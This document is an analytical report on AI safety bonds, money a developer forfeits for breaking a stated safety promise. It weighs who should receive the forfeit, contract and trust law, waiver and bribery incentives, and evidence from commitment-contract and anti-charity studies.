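# Who should receive a forfeited AI safety bond, and who would enforce it

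## What a safety bond is and why its recipient matters

A safety bond is money that an AI developer puts at risk and loses if it breaks a stated safety promise. It is a large version of the commitment contract, in which someone stakes money on reaching their own goal. In *Can Commitment Bonds Help You stickK to your goals?*, Ian Ayres (2008) introduced stickK, a website for such contracts that he co-founded. Users pick a goal, a stake and a referee. For example, someone might stake $100 a week on losing weight. Users get their money back if they succeed, and if they fail, it goes to a charity or to someone they have designated.

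A bond for an AI company has the same parts. The developer makes the promise and supplies the money. A holder keeps the money in the meantime, and a judge (an arbitrator, an auditor or a court) decides whether the developer broke the promise. The claimant alleges the breach and pursues payment. The recipient gets the forfeit, which is the sum the developer loses if the judge finds a breach. One party can fill several of these roles. The claimant is usually also the recipient, though a contract can separate the two.

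This report uses one example throughout, in which a developer stakes $500 million on a promise not to release a model without a named safeguard. The safeguard is a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and an outside team must have tried and failed to bypass it before release. If the developer releases the model without a filter that has passed this test, it forfeits the $500 million, written F in formulas.

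The $500 million would be new, but the promise itself is ordinary. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. Amazon, for example, promises not to publicly deploy a model that exceeds its danger thresholds unless appropriate mitigations are in place.

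As of December 2026, no frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, appears to have posted a safety bond. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House accord on AI that September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The bonds that some writers have proposed for AI work differently from a safety bond. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, the developer issues a catastrophe bond, and a company set up for the purpose holds investors' money as collateral. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) suggests a similar instrument that would have to pay higher yields for riskier systems. Under either scheme, a riskier developer would pay more for capital, but the investors would lose their principal in a disaster. A safety bond takes the developer's own money if it breaks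 its promise, whether or not a disaster follows.

### Promises without money behind them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onward. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero. Still, outsiders had no good way to check whether companies kept the commitments, and companies faced no penalty under them if they did not.

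Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a more specific example of a promise that changed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version in September 2023. It tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Some of the most demanding measures, such as security against state-level theft of model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) called "nonbinding but publicly-declared" when announcing the change.

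Anthropic still promises to hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if every competitor near that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk while Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can also pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The capability thresholds also turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

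Anthropic changed its pause commitment before the harder thresholds arrived, rather than releasing a model in breach of it. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has to agree. If an outside party had held a $500 million bond, the board could still have rewritten the policy, but doing so would not have recovered the money. This only works if the bond fixes the wording of the promise on the day of the deposit. A bond on "the policy as amended from time to time" would secure nothing, because the board could amend the promise.

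Even a well-drafted bond on the old promise might never have paid out. The policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if competitors pressed ahead without equivalent ones. The clause was narrow in the policy's first version and broader in the second. A developer with $500 million at stake would surely want it in the bond too. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

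Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, goes further and doubts that binding promises are a good idea here at all. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He argues that because the field moves so fast, a rigid commitment can hold a company to something that no longer helps safety, and staff then follow the letter of the rule while neglecting its purpose. He also felt that the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's assessment of its own risks. These objections apply even more strongly to bonds, because the prospect of losing $500 million for breaking the letter of a promise would increase all of those pressures. They are probably good reasons not to bond a vague pledge to pause whenever risk becomes unacceptable. They are weaker against a promise that lasts a year or two and whose breach outsiders can see, such as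 a promise not to release a model or to keep a filter running.

### Who could sue, and for what

Suppose the developer announces on its website that it will pay $500 million to a named charity if it releases the model without the filter. In common-law countries the charity would have a hard time collecting, because a promise generally becomes a contract only when someone gives something in return for it, and here nobody has. American courts are sometimes more willing to enforce pledges to charities, but relying on that would be risky with $500 million at stake. So the developer needs a counterparty that gives something in return for the promise. For instance, a safety organisation could agree to test the filter.

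The charity is still not a party to that contract. American courts let a non-party sue if the two signatories meant to give it the benefit of the promise, and lawyers call such a non-party an intended third-party beneficiary. A charity that the contract names as payee should qualify. Members of the public, whom the unfiltered model would endanger, benefit from the promise too, but a court would most likely treat them as incidental beneficiaries, who cannot sue. English law has had a similar rule by statute since 1999. However, the signatories can often amend or cancel their contract until the beneficiary has accepted it, relied on it or gone to court. A developer and a friendly counterparty could therefore cancel the bond a week before the release, unless they had made the recipient's right irrevocable at the start.

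A recipient with the right to sue may still not get the money. Courts let parties agree in advance on the damages for a breach if the figure is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but they refuse to enforce a figure chosen to punish. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, this penalty rule also covers bonds, and a court should not enforce any part of the sum that exceeds the loss the breach caused. This is a problem for a safety bond, because its purpose is to deter. When the developer ships the model without the filter, the charity has lost nothing, and neither, really, has the testing organisation. The public may be in danger, but there is no loss to measure unless somebody misuses the model, and then the loss could far exceed $500 million. English courts have applied a looser test since 2015. They ask whether the sum is out of all proportion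 to the innocent party's legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept, and a safety organisation could argue that it has such an interest.

Doubt about whether a forfeiture can be collected has also come up with much smaller sums. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) describes how James Hurman, a New Zealander, auctioned a promise in 2008 to pay the winner NZ$1,000 for every cigarette he smoked afterward. The winning bid was only NZ$300. Bidders may have thought that Hurman would never smoke again, or that they could never collect if he did. Abramowicz and Ayres note that nobody knew whether a New Zealand court would enforce so severe a forfeiture. Hurman stayed off cigarettes, so no court had to decide.

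Most of these difficulties shrink if the developer hands over the money on the first day. Abramowicz and Ayres suggest an upfront deposit wherever collection is a worry, and escrow for governments that make promises to one another. In an escrow, a neutral agent, typically a bank, holds the money under written instructions. The agent would pay the $500 million to the recipient on receiving the judge's certificate of breach, or return it to the developer on a fixed date if no certificate had arrived. The recipient would not have to sue the developer, although the escrow agreement should let it enforce the instructions against the agent. The penalty rule would still apply, since courts can order the return of an excessive deposit, but the developer would have to bring the case and argue in public that the amount it pledged on its own safety promise was too high.

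A trust changes more, because the developer transfers ownership of the money to a trustee, who must hold it for the developer if a stated event never happens and for the recipient if it does. The recipient can then enforce its rights as a beneficiary of the trust, without showing that anyone gave anything in return for the promise. The penalty rule is also less likely to apply, because it concerns sums that fall due for breach of contract, and a trustee who hands over trust property after a stated event is not collecting damages. The trust deed should therefore describe the event (release without the filter) and avoid the word "breach". A judge who cares more about substance than form might still apply the rule. No court has ruled on a safety bond, because none exists.

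### Three tests for a recipient

Once the money is in trust, a developer that ships without the filter is $500 million poorer on paper. Its real loss depends partly on who gets the money. Let *a*, the developer's sympathy for the recipient, be what a dollar in the recipient's hands is worth to the developer: 1 for its own affiliate, 0 for a stranger, and less than 0 for a cause it dislikes. If the recipient gets a share *s* of the forfeit and the rest goes where it does the developer no good, the loss is

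$$L = F(1 - as).$$

When *s* = 1, a developer that forfeits $500 million to its own foundation loses roughly nothing. If the money goes to a research fund whose work the developer partly wanted to fund anyway, with *a* at 0.4, it loses $300 million. It loses the full $500 million if the recipient is a stranger, and $600 million if the recipient is an anti-charity, an organisation the developer opposes, with *a* at −0.2. The first test of a recipient is therefore how much the developer loses when the money goes there.

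Whether anyone would press the claim is a separate matter. Let *q* be the developer's estimate of the chance that a breach ends in payment. If releasing early is worth *G* to the developer, and money is all it cares about, the bond deters only when

$$qL > G.$$

Suppose early release is worth $200 million. If the recipient is a stranger and *q* is 0.9, the developer expects to lose $450 million by releasing early, so it waits for the filter. If *q* is 0.3, it expects to lose $150 million, so it releases early. Escrow and trusts help, but they don't raise *q* to 1, because somebody still has to notice the breach, gather evidence that may sit inside the company, and put it before the judge. That costs money, which a claimant will pay only if it expects something in return. A claimant may also hold back because it depends on the developer for grants or access to models, or because it fears a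 counterclaim. Abramowicz and Ayres expect that companies which make promises to each other may tacitly agree to ignore a missed goal for that last reason.

The last test is whether the recipient would gain from a breach or from a private deal. The recipient could collect up to $500 million if the developer releases an unfiltered model. If it has any influence over the outcome, it might help cause the breach or choose not to prevent it, and the result would be an induced breach. For example, a testing organisation that stood to collect could delay its work on the filter until the developer lost patience. A private deal requires less scheming. Suppose the developer has already released the model, and the recipient, which is also the claimant, thinks a contested claim is worth $200 million after costs and the risk of losing. The developer expects the same fight to cost it $300 million. Any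 payment between those figures leaves both better off than a fight, so the developer might pay $250 million for a waiver, an agreement not to pursue the forfeit. The judge would never hear of the breach, and the developer would pay only half of the $500 million bond. If the claimant is the developer's friend, the waiver could cost close to nothing.

It is hard to find a recipient that does well on all three tests, because a recipient that wants the money has a reason to file a claim but also a reason to welcome a breach. One with no interest in the $500 million would never provoke a breach, but it might never file a claim either.

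## When a recipient will press a claim, and when it will sell a waiver

Suppose the developer has released the model without the filter, and one organisation is both claimant and recipient. It has to decide whether a claim is worth the trouble. Let *p* be the chance that the judge finds a breach if the organisation files, *s* its share of the forfeit, and *c* its legal costs. Let *r* be the value of any grants, model access or other goodwill that it would lose by filing. The organisation may also want AI companies to keep their promises whether or not it earns anything, and *v* is what enforcement is worth to it for that reason. It will claim if

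$$psF + v > c + r.$$

In this example, the forfeit *F* is still $500 million, *p* is 0.6, *c* is $10 million, *r* is $20 million and *v* is zero. A recipient of the whole forfeit expects $300 million from a claim that costs it $30 million, so it files. With a 20% share it expects $60 million and still files. With a 10% share it expects $30 million, which only covers its costs, so it has no reason to file. A developer can then put *q*, the chance that a breach ends in payment, at zero, even though a judge would probably find a breach if someone filed a claim.

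Retaliation could easily be the largest cost. A safety organisation that gets much of its budget from the developer might estimate *r* at $100 million, and it would then file only if its share were at least about 37%.

### The price of a waiver

The recipient could also sell a waiver. If the money is in trust, the recipient does this by never asking the judge for a certificate of breach. The developer gets its $500 million back and pays the recipient separately. If *v* is zero, the recipient will accept no less than it expects to make by pressing the claim, which is *psF* − *c* − *r*.

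If the developer loses the case, it loses the whole forfeit, however the contract divides the money. It also has its own legal costs, *d*. If it neither likes nor dislikes the recipient, it will pay up to *pF* + *d* for a waiver. With *d* at $10 million, the ranges are as follows.

| Recipient's share | Least the recipient accepts | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $270 million | $310 million |
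| 20% | $30 million | $310 million |
| 10% | No reason to claim | Nothing |

The developer pays nothing in the last row because the recipient's threat to file is not credible. In the other two rows, the price depends on who bargains better. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) uses the same set-up for an official who catches an offender and can take a bribe instead of reporting the offence. The bribe is always less than the fine, so bribery weakens deterrence. A waiver is usually a lawful settlement of a private claim, but the same arithmetic applies.

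Early release is worth $200 million to the developer. If the two sides split the difference, a recipient with the full share would sell its waiver for $290 million, and one with a 20% share would sell for $170 million. If the recipient is sure to notice the breach, the developer facing the $290 million price waits for the filter. At $170 million, it releases early, buys the waiver and comes out $30 million ahead. To keep the price above $200 million, the recipient's share has to exceed 40% if the two sides split the difference, or about 77% if the developer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

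A recipient that cares about enforcement will hold out for more, since *v* raises the lowest price it accepts. No deal is possible once *v* exceeds the width of the range, which is

$$(1 - s)pF + c + r + d.$$

That comes to $40 million with a full share and $280 million with a 20% share. A watchdog with *v* at $100 million would therefore refuse every offer if it were due the whole forfeit, but with a 20% share it would sell for anything above $130 million. Outsiders can't observe *v*, and an organisation may not know its own until it gets an offer. A safety group could do a lot of good with $130 million, and its board might feel obliged to take the money.

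### Paying the enforcer the whole fine

Economists have argued for giving the enforcer the whole fine since *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed it for the law in general, as a way to prevent bribery. A public official gains little by reporting an offender, while the offender may face a large fine, so both do better with a bribe. Under the proposal, private people and firms would investigate offences, bring the cases and keep the fines. An enforcer who could collect the whole fine would have no reason to accept a smaller bribe. An enforcer who lost would have to pay the defendant's legal expenses. A similar rule in a safety bond would add $4 million to the expected cost of the claim above, and rather more to that of a weak claim.

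A recipient with a full share may still sell a waiver at a price both sides would accept, because they can save $40 million in costs by settling. But the full share keeps that price close to what the developer would expect to lose before the judge.

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that this system would produce too much enforcement. If the state caught every offender, the right fine would equal the harm done. But catching people is expensive, so it is cheaper to catch a few and fine them heavily. The high fine is meant to save money on enforcement, but a private enforcer who keeps the fine will spend more to catch offenders. In their model, raising the fine always increases the chance of conviction under private enforcement, whereas an ideal public enforcer would usually respond by catching fewer people. They noted that this comparison with an ideal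 public enforcer did not settle the case for real public enforcement.

A safety bond would create the same pressure. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7 is worth $50 million to a recipient with the full share and $10 million to one with a 20% share. The first could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars more on lawyers and investigators, and the developer would probably do the same. This spending seems tolerable for a single promise about a dangerous capability, given how much harm a breach could do.

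False claims are a bigger problem. Suppose the developer did wait for the filter, but the recipient has a 10% chance of persuading the judge that the outside team's test was too easy. With a full share, the claim is worth $50 million before costs and $20 million after them. The threat to file is therefore credible, and the developer would pay up to $60 million to avoid the claim. With a 20% share, the claim is worth only $10 million before the same $30 million in costs, so the recipient wouldn't file.

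Polinsky and Shavell call this extortion and point out that it weakens deterrence too. A developer that has to pay even when it keeps its promise gains less by keeping it. If the two sides again split the difference, the honest developer pays $40 million and the dishonest one $290 million, so honesty saves $250 million instead of $290 million. In their numerical example, bribery and extortion together mean that the law can deter only violations that gain the offender up to $539, instead of up to $1,100.

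They conclude that an enforcer's reward should be either low enough to remove the temptation to frame innocent people or high enough to stop bribery, depending on the case. The high reward looks better for a safety bond because the developer can also discourage false claims by writing a clear promise. If the wording keeps the chance of a wrong finding below 6%, a false claim doesn't cover the recipient's costs even at a full share.

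Private enforcers can also do too little, as A. Mitchell Polinsky argued in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980). They have to cover their costs from the fines they collect, while a government can run enforcement at a loss when the harm justifies it. If offenders can't pay fines large enough to match the harm, private enforcers will enforce less than society would want. A lone enforcer has a further reason to hold back, because it collects no fine for an offence it deters. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens this part of Polinsky's argument, and finds that intensive monitoring may be impossible to obtain from such an enforcer.

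If a bond works well and the developer is only 2% likely to break its promise, watching for a breach is worth at most $5.4 million to a recipient with a full share (2% of $270 million) and $600,000 to one with a 20% share. That might be enough to fund noticing that a model is on sale and lacks a filter, but it may not be enough to fund finding out whether the outside team really tried to bypass the filter. A bond that relies on such inside information should therefore pay for monitoring separately, whether or not a breach occurs.

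### Buying permission in advance

The developer could also try to buy its waiver before the release instead of after the breach, and then giving the recipient a full share helps much less. Garoupa and Klerman (2010), in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, mention in passing that an offender might pay an enforcer for a licence to commit the crime. Because the safety bond is working, a developer without a waiver will wait for the filter, and the recipient will get nothing. If the recipient doesn't care about enforcement, any price between zero and the $200 million value of early release leaves both of them better off. They might settle on $100 million, whether the recipient's share is 20% or 100%.

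A recipient with an irrevocable right can still sell a waiver by agreeing not to use that right. *Broadcast Contracting* (Geis 2012) discusses another protection against renegotiation, choosing a counterparty whose reputation would suffer if it agreed to renegotiate. In the paper's example, Ford promises all its customers a five-year warranty through a contract with Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate. A bond likewise needs a recipient that would object to waiving the claim, or more than one party with the power to claim.

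### More than one claimant

Simply dividing the money among several recipients makes a claim less likely. If ten charities each get 10% of the forfeit and would each have to pay for their own case, none of them has a reason to claim. Investors in corporate bonds have a similar problem, and Geis describes the usual solution: a trustee watches the borrower and sues on behalf of all the investors. The contract may require holders of perhaps half the debt to object before the trustee can act. This screens out frivolous suits, but a developer would only have to win over the trustee or enough of the holders to avoid a suit.

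A more promising approach is to let several claimants pursue the same forfeit and give the recipient's share to whichever files first. Landes and Posner noticed that an offender would then be reluctant to pay a bribe, because any other enforcer could still bring the case, but they added that the first enforcer might be the only one with the evidence. Garoupa and Klerman built this into their model, in which bribery is futile when many enforcers know about an offence, but allowing many to enforce doesn't help if only one knows.

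They found some support for this in English history. For centuries private informers prosecuted minor offences, often for half the fine. Elizabeth I and James I sometimes gave one person the sole right to prosecute an offence, and those monopolists were notorious for blackmail. James eventually imprisoned one of them, Sir Stephen Proctor, in the Tower of London. When anyone could prosecute, some well-known offenders refused to settle with their accusers because they expected another informer to come forward. But an informer who alone knew of an offence could still extract a payment.

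In the running example, if the developer had to buy waivers one at a time, two informed claimants with a full share would be enough to make the deal too expensive. Each would want at least $270 million, and the developer will pay only $310 million in total. With a 20% share, the developer could buy off ten claimants for $300 million, but an eleventh would push the total above its limit.

The developer can get around this with an all-or-nothing offer. Suppose it tells both full-share claimants that it will pay only if both sign. If either refuses, they race to file. Each claimant's even chance of winning is worth $135 million if only the winner bears any costs, so the developer can buy both waivers for a little over $270 million in total. The price could be far lower before the release, when the developer can announce that it will release the model only if every claimant signs. A claimant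 who refuses then gets nothing, because there will be no breach, so a claimant interested only in money will sign for almost any sum.

*Renegotiation-Blocking Through Financial Claims* (Boukouras, 2014) analyses this kind of offer. In the paper, two parties who want to bind themselves issue claims to outsiders, and each claim pays a large penalty if the parties ever renegotiate. If the parties know how many claims exist, they can buy them all back for almost nothing. But if they don't know the number or the holders, they can never be sure they have bought the last one, so renegotiation fails. Boukouras suggests that the parties could print a large pile of claims, destroy a random handful without counting, and give the rest to people in a marketplace.

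A safety bond could get a similar effect more simply by giving the right to claim to a group too large and changeable to list. There is a precedent in employment law. Geis describes a "Fair Employment" mark that Ian Ayres, the co-founder of stickK, designed with Jennifer Gerarda Brown. An employer that uses the mark promises not to discriminate by sexual orientation, and anyone who has worked there or applied for a job can sue if it does. For a safety bond, an obvious group would be the developer's current and former staff. They are also the people most likely to know whether the filter passed its test, so a developer could not assume that it had paid everyone who had the evidence.

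### Would a ban on waivers work?

The bond could also forbid waivers. England barred its informers from settling out of court, but according to Garoupa and Klerman, the ban was largely unenforceable and prosecutions under it were rare. This is not surprising, since both parties to such a deal want to keep it quiet.

Polinsky and Shavell's model gives a rough idea of how severe the penalties under a ban would have to be. To deter a deal, the two sides' combined expected penalties must exceed their combined gain from it. If a secret waiver has a 10% chance of being discovered, the combined penalties must exceed $400 million when the recipient has a full share and $2.8 billion when it has a 20% share. Making the developer forfeit the $500 million on discovery would be enough for the full share, provided none of it went to the recipient, but no plausible penalty would be enough for the 20% share.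 A ban therefore works best alongside a large share and can't really replace one.

In the thirteenth century, victims could prosecute crimes themselves by a procedure called an appeal. They received no part of any fine, and they settled about 40% of their cases. Royal judges then began sending settled cases to a jury anyway. This left defendants with little reason to pay for a settlement, and the judges didn't have to detect secret ones. Settlements became less common, as the judges wanted, but the number of appeals also fell by more than half, because many victims had been suing in the hope of a settlement.

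A safety bond could use the same rule, so that once anyone files a notice of breach, the judge finishes the inquiry even if the claimant drops out. The claimant would need a share big enough to make filing worthwhile without a settlement, which in the running example means more than 10%. The rule also would not stop the parties from making a deal before anyone files.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Contracting with Third Parties*, are more optimistic that secret deals can be prevented. In their example, an architect and a builder each know how good the other's work was, but no court can tell. Their contract requires both to report on the work and punishes both if the reports disagree. If the punishment is to tear down the building, the two will agree afterwards to spare it, but they can't cancel a fine owed to a third party between themselves. Oliver Hart and John Moore had objected that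 the third party could conspire with the builder to extract a fine from the architect and then share it. Baliga and Sjöström show that a well-designed contract can prevent this, even with a corruptible third party, as long as secret deals are subject to the same limits as the original contract. The hearing is private, so when the builder asks for his share, the third party can deny that there was ever a fine, and nobody enforcing the side deal can prove otherwise.

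The forfeiture of a $500 million safety bond would be hard to keep private, and probably shouldn't be kept private. A side deal could therefore depend on an event that anyone can check, such as the trustee returning the money to the developer. Baliga and Sjöström find a similar difficulty with a team whose output everyone can see. A third party is useless in that case unless the contract includes a whistle-blowing clause, which lets the third party secretly report a corrupt offer to the judge, who then punishes whoever made it.

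A safety bond could include such a clause and reward any recipient that proves the developer tried to buy its silence. The reward would have to be larger than the price of the waiver, which might tempt recipients to solicit offers just to report them. Garoupa and Klerman give an example of an overly generous reward backfiring. In 1744 Parliament offered ten shillings to anyone who handed a beggar over to a magistrate. Beggars would accept a few days in a house of correction for less than that, so people paid them to beg and split the reward with them.

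A cheaper option is to make waivers unreliable. Lambsdorff argues in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement* that a government can deter bribery by making corrupt bargains hard to enforce, even if that means letting people keep what they took. A bond's terms would similarly void every waiver and let a recipient that had accepted money for one keep it and still file. A developer that paid $170 million up front would then have no enforceable protection from a claim. It could instead promise to pay after the trustee had returned the $500 million, but the recipient would have to trust the developer, since the recipient could hardly ask a court to enforce a void agreement.

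This should stop most deals between strangers, but it would do much less where the two sides expect to keep working together. Polinsky and Shavell note that an official may honour a corrupt bargain in order to attract more bribes later. A recipient that relies on the developer for yearly grants or access to its models has a similar reason not to press its claim, and the developer might never need to mention a waiver.

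## Paying a cause the developer dislikes

An opponent of the developer does not depend on it for grants or model access, and is the recipient the developer would least want to pay. In 1980 the psychologist G. Terence Wilson described weight-loss programmes that used the same kind of reluctance by making people who missed their targets forfeit money to an organisation they disliked.

The idea came up again in November 2007, just before stickK launched. The American Prospect's *Weight Loss Incentives* discussed a scheme by two economists in which dieters who failed would lose their money to a charity. The post called the incentives backwards, because those dieters could take comfort in having helped a good cause, and proposed starting with a questionnaire about the dieter's political values instead.

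stickK does something similar by letting users name an anti-charity. stickK's *What's an Anti-Charity?* lists organisations on both sides of various disputes, so that every user can find an enemy. The list includes the NRA Foundation and a gun-control group, opponents and defenders of abortion rights, and the fan clubs of Arsenal and Chelsea. It also has one super PAC for Donald Trump and one for Joe Biden. (A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.)

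### What dislike adds to the loss

When a single recipient gets the whole forfeit, the developer's loss depends only on *F* and its sympathy for that recipient, *a*:

$$L = F(1 - a).$$

A sympathy of −0.2 means that the developer would pay 20 cents to stop the cause from getting a dollar of someone else's money. Forfeiting $500 million to that cause is therefore as bad for the developer as losing $600 million.

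Dislike also makes a waiver more painful, because the developer has to buy it from a body it dislikes. In the running example, with a neutral recipient and a full share, the price of a waiver was between $270 million and $310 million. If *a* is −0.2, the lowest price the recipient accepts is still $270 million, and the most the developer will pay falls only to about $308 million. (This leaves out any pleasure the developer takes in the recipient's legal bills.) If they split the difference at $289 million, the developer feels a loss of $347 million, compared with $290 million for a waiver from a neutral recipient.

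Choosing a cause the developer dislikes doesn't remove the need to give that cause a large share of the forfeit. If it gets only 20% and the rest goes to strangers, the developer offers less for a waiver, because the cause would receive the whole waiver payment but only a fifth of a forfeit. The midpoint falls from $170 million to about $149 million. Paying that feels to the developer like paying $179 million, which is still less than the $200 million that early release is worth, so the waiver is still worth buying. Dislike also does little to stop the cause from selling permission in advance. It lowers the most the developer would pay from $200 million to $167 million, but a cause that cared only about money would accept far less.

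An opponent's independence matters more for whether anyone files a claim. In the running example, a recipient with $20 million of the developer's goodwill to lose needs more than 10% of the forfeit to make a claim worthwhile, while a recipient with none to lose needs only a little over 3%.

### What stickK's records show

Nobody has tried an anti-charity bond on a company, so the evidence comes from individuals, mostly on stickK. *Sticky Goals* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studied 75,828 public goals on the site, about 70% of them related to health, and described how it works. Users stake between $5 and $9,999 a week, report their own progress and can ask a referee to check the reports. If a user doesn't report, the site counts that as a failure and automatically charges their credit card. The recipient doesn't have to do anything to get the money. stickK says it has no relationship with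 the anti-charities, which receive "unsolicited donations". The site's records can therefore show whether the threat of paying a disliked cause motivates people, but not whether the recipient would pursue a claim.

*Choosing more aggressive commitment contracts for others than for the self* (Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEps, 2023) analysed 17,654 commitment contracts on stickK. Fewer than a third had money at stake. Users who staked money were 60 percentage points more likely to report success than those who did not. Among those who staked money, users who named an anti-charity, a cause they opposed, were 6 percentage points more likely to report success than those who named a friend or a charity they supported.

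On these figures, having money at stake matters about ten times as much as who gets it. Even the 6 points may not be due to the recipient, because users chose their own contracts. Someone determined enough to risk paying a hated organisation might have succeeded anyway. They also have more reason to lie about the result, since admitting failure would send their money to that organisation.

The best-known study of weight loss on the site has the same weaknesses. *Association Between Monetary Deposits and Weight Loss in Online Commitment Contracts* (Lesser, Thompson and Luft, 2016) looked at 3,857 people who signed up in 2013, measuring weekly weight loss as a percentage of body weight. Compared with users who had staked nothing, those with an anti-charity reported losing 0.33 points more a week, those with a charity 0.28 points more, and those with a friend as recipient 0.25 points more. For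 someone who weighs 200 pounds, the difference between an anti-charity and a charity is a tenth of a pound a week.

Lesser had earlier told MDedge, in *Lose weight or lose money*, that there was no statistical difference between the charity and anti-charity groups. "People are averse to losing money wherever it goes," he said. These results also all rely on users' own reports. Users whose contracts had no way of verifying their weight reported larger losses than users whose contracts did. In a press release from his employer, Palo Alto Medical Foundation Research Institute (2016), Lesser said that having someone watch probably kept people more honest. The study could not show whether the deposits caused the extra weight loss or more motivated people chose to make them.

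stickK's own marketing is much less careful. stickK's *FAQ* gives the benefit of its contracts as "up to 3x" in one answer and as more than a fivefold improvement in another. Beeminder, a rival site that also charges users who miss their goals, calls the comparison of stickK's weight-loss contracts "hopelessly confounded". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is right.

Random assignment would solve the problem of self-selection, and Brimhall and colleagues did assign contracts at random to one group of 86 people. Participants looked for particular letters in blocks of text over ten rounds, and each wrong answer moved 25 cents from their $2.50 to an organisation they either supported or opposed. The researchers saw a pattern that favoured the anti-charity, but called their results preliminary. The experiment and its stakes were very small, so it gives some reason to think that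 dislike motivates people, but no basis for choosing the value of *a* for a $500 million bond.

### Who would choose such a penalty

The same researchers mainly studied which contracts people choose. In their first experiment, 252 people picked an organisation they supported and one they opposed. Some chose which of the two would get the money they lost on the letter-finding task, while others chose for a stranger. 4% chose the anti-charity for themselves, and 33% chose it for the stranger. In three later experiments, people imagined a contract for a goal such as regular exercise, and the gaps were smaller.

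| Experiment | Chose an anti-charity for themselves | Chose one for someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-finding for real money (252 people) | 4% | 33% |
| New Year's resolutions (400 people) | 38% | 51% |
| Exercising three times a week (1,001 people) | 39% | 50% |
| The same choice, with close friends added (1,106 people) | 46% | 58% for a stranger, 45% for a close friend |

In the remaining experiment, 150 people read about a man who wanted to exercise more and rated the two contracts on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the anti-charity contract as more effective than the supported-charity contract (5.23 against 4.39) but less morally appropriate (2.99 against 5.69). In the experiment with 1,001 people, participants thought that others needed the harsher penalty more than they did themselves. Beliefs about effectiveness accounted for over 70% of the gap between choices for oneself and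 for others, and moral judgements for under 2%.

A developer that volunteers a safety bond chooses the recipient for itself, so the 4% is probably the better guide to what it would do. A regulator or large customer that demands a bond would be choosing for someone else, and might well ask for a harsher recipient than the developer thinks it needs. Brimhall and colleagues warn that people pushed towards an anti-charity may respond by staking less. If *a* is −0.2, a developer that accepts a cause it dislikes as the recipient, in exchange for cutting its bond from $500 million to below about $417 million, has less to lose than before.

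### How much people dislike paying an opponent

Gershon and Fridman (2022), in *Individuals prefer to harm their own group rather than help an opposing group*, told people in the United States and Britain that the researchers would donate to organisations on both sides of a political issue such as abortion or gun control. Some participants had to choose between adding $1 to the other side's donation and taking $1 from their own side's. Only 25.8% chose to add to the other side's. Among people who thought their own side made better use of each dollar, the figure was 22.8%, even though taking the dollar away did more damage to their cause.

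In a second experiment, 268 people chose repeatedly between giving the other side $1 and taking various amounts from their own side's $10. On average, they were willing to take up to $3.85 from their own side to avoid giving the other side $1, though the median was only $1.50. 28% gave up their own side's entire $10 rather than let the other side have $1, so the average would probably have been higher if the choices had gone beyond $10.

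These answers compare one donation with another, while *a* measures a donation against the developer's own money. If someone values a dollar for their own side as much as 10 cents in their own pocket, the median answer converts to a sympathy of −0.15 and the average to about −0.39. So −0.2 is plausible for an ordinary partisan thinking about a dollar, but the same person might not feel 500 million times as strongly about $500 million.

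Gershon and Fridman think people are mostly protecting their identity as group members. When participants first wrote about a time they had identified strongly with their party, the share willing to add to the other side's donation fell from 41.1% to 30.4%. Keeping the choice anonymous made no difference in a supplementary study, which suggests people were not just worried about their reputation.

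The feeling also depends on the recipient and on what other people do. Critics led by Kasper ran a version with individual opponents instead of organisations, and 70.2% of their participants chose to help the opponent. Fridman and Gershon (2023) tried both versions in *Reply to Kasper et al.* and found that 33.2% were willing to help an opposing organisation and 46.7% an opposing individual. In another of the original experiments, the share of participants who chose to add to the other side's donation rose from 39.2% to 57.7% when they read that 70% of people on their own side had done so. A company's leaders could probably soften employees' dislike in the same way, by presenting the forfeit as a cost that sensible colleagues had accepted.

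### Whose dislike counts in a company

A company doesn't have a political identity in the way a person does. Its shareholders may include pension funds and index funds whose members vote for different parties. For them, paying $500 million to a political opponent of the chief executive is about as bad as paying it to anyone else, so *a* is close to zero unless the recipient will use the money against the company.

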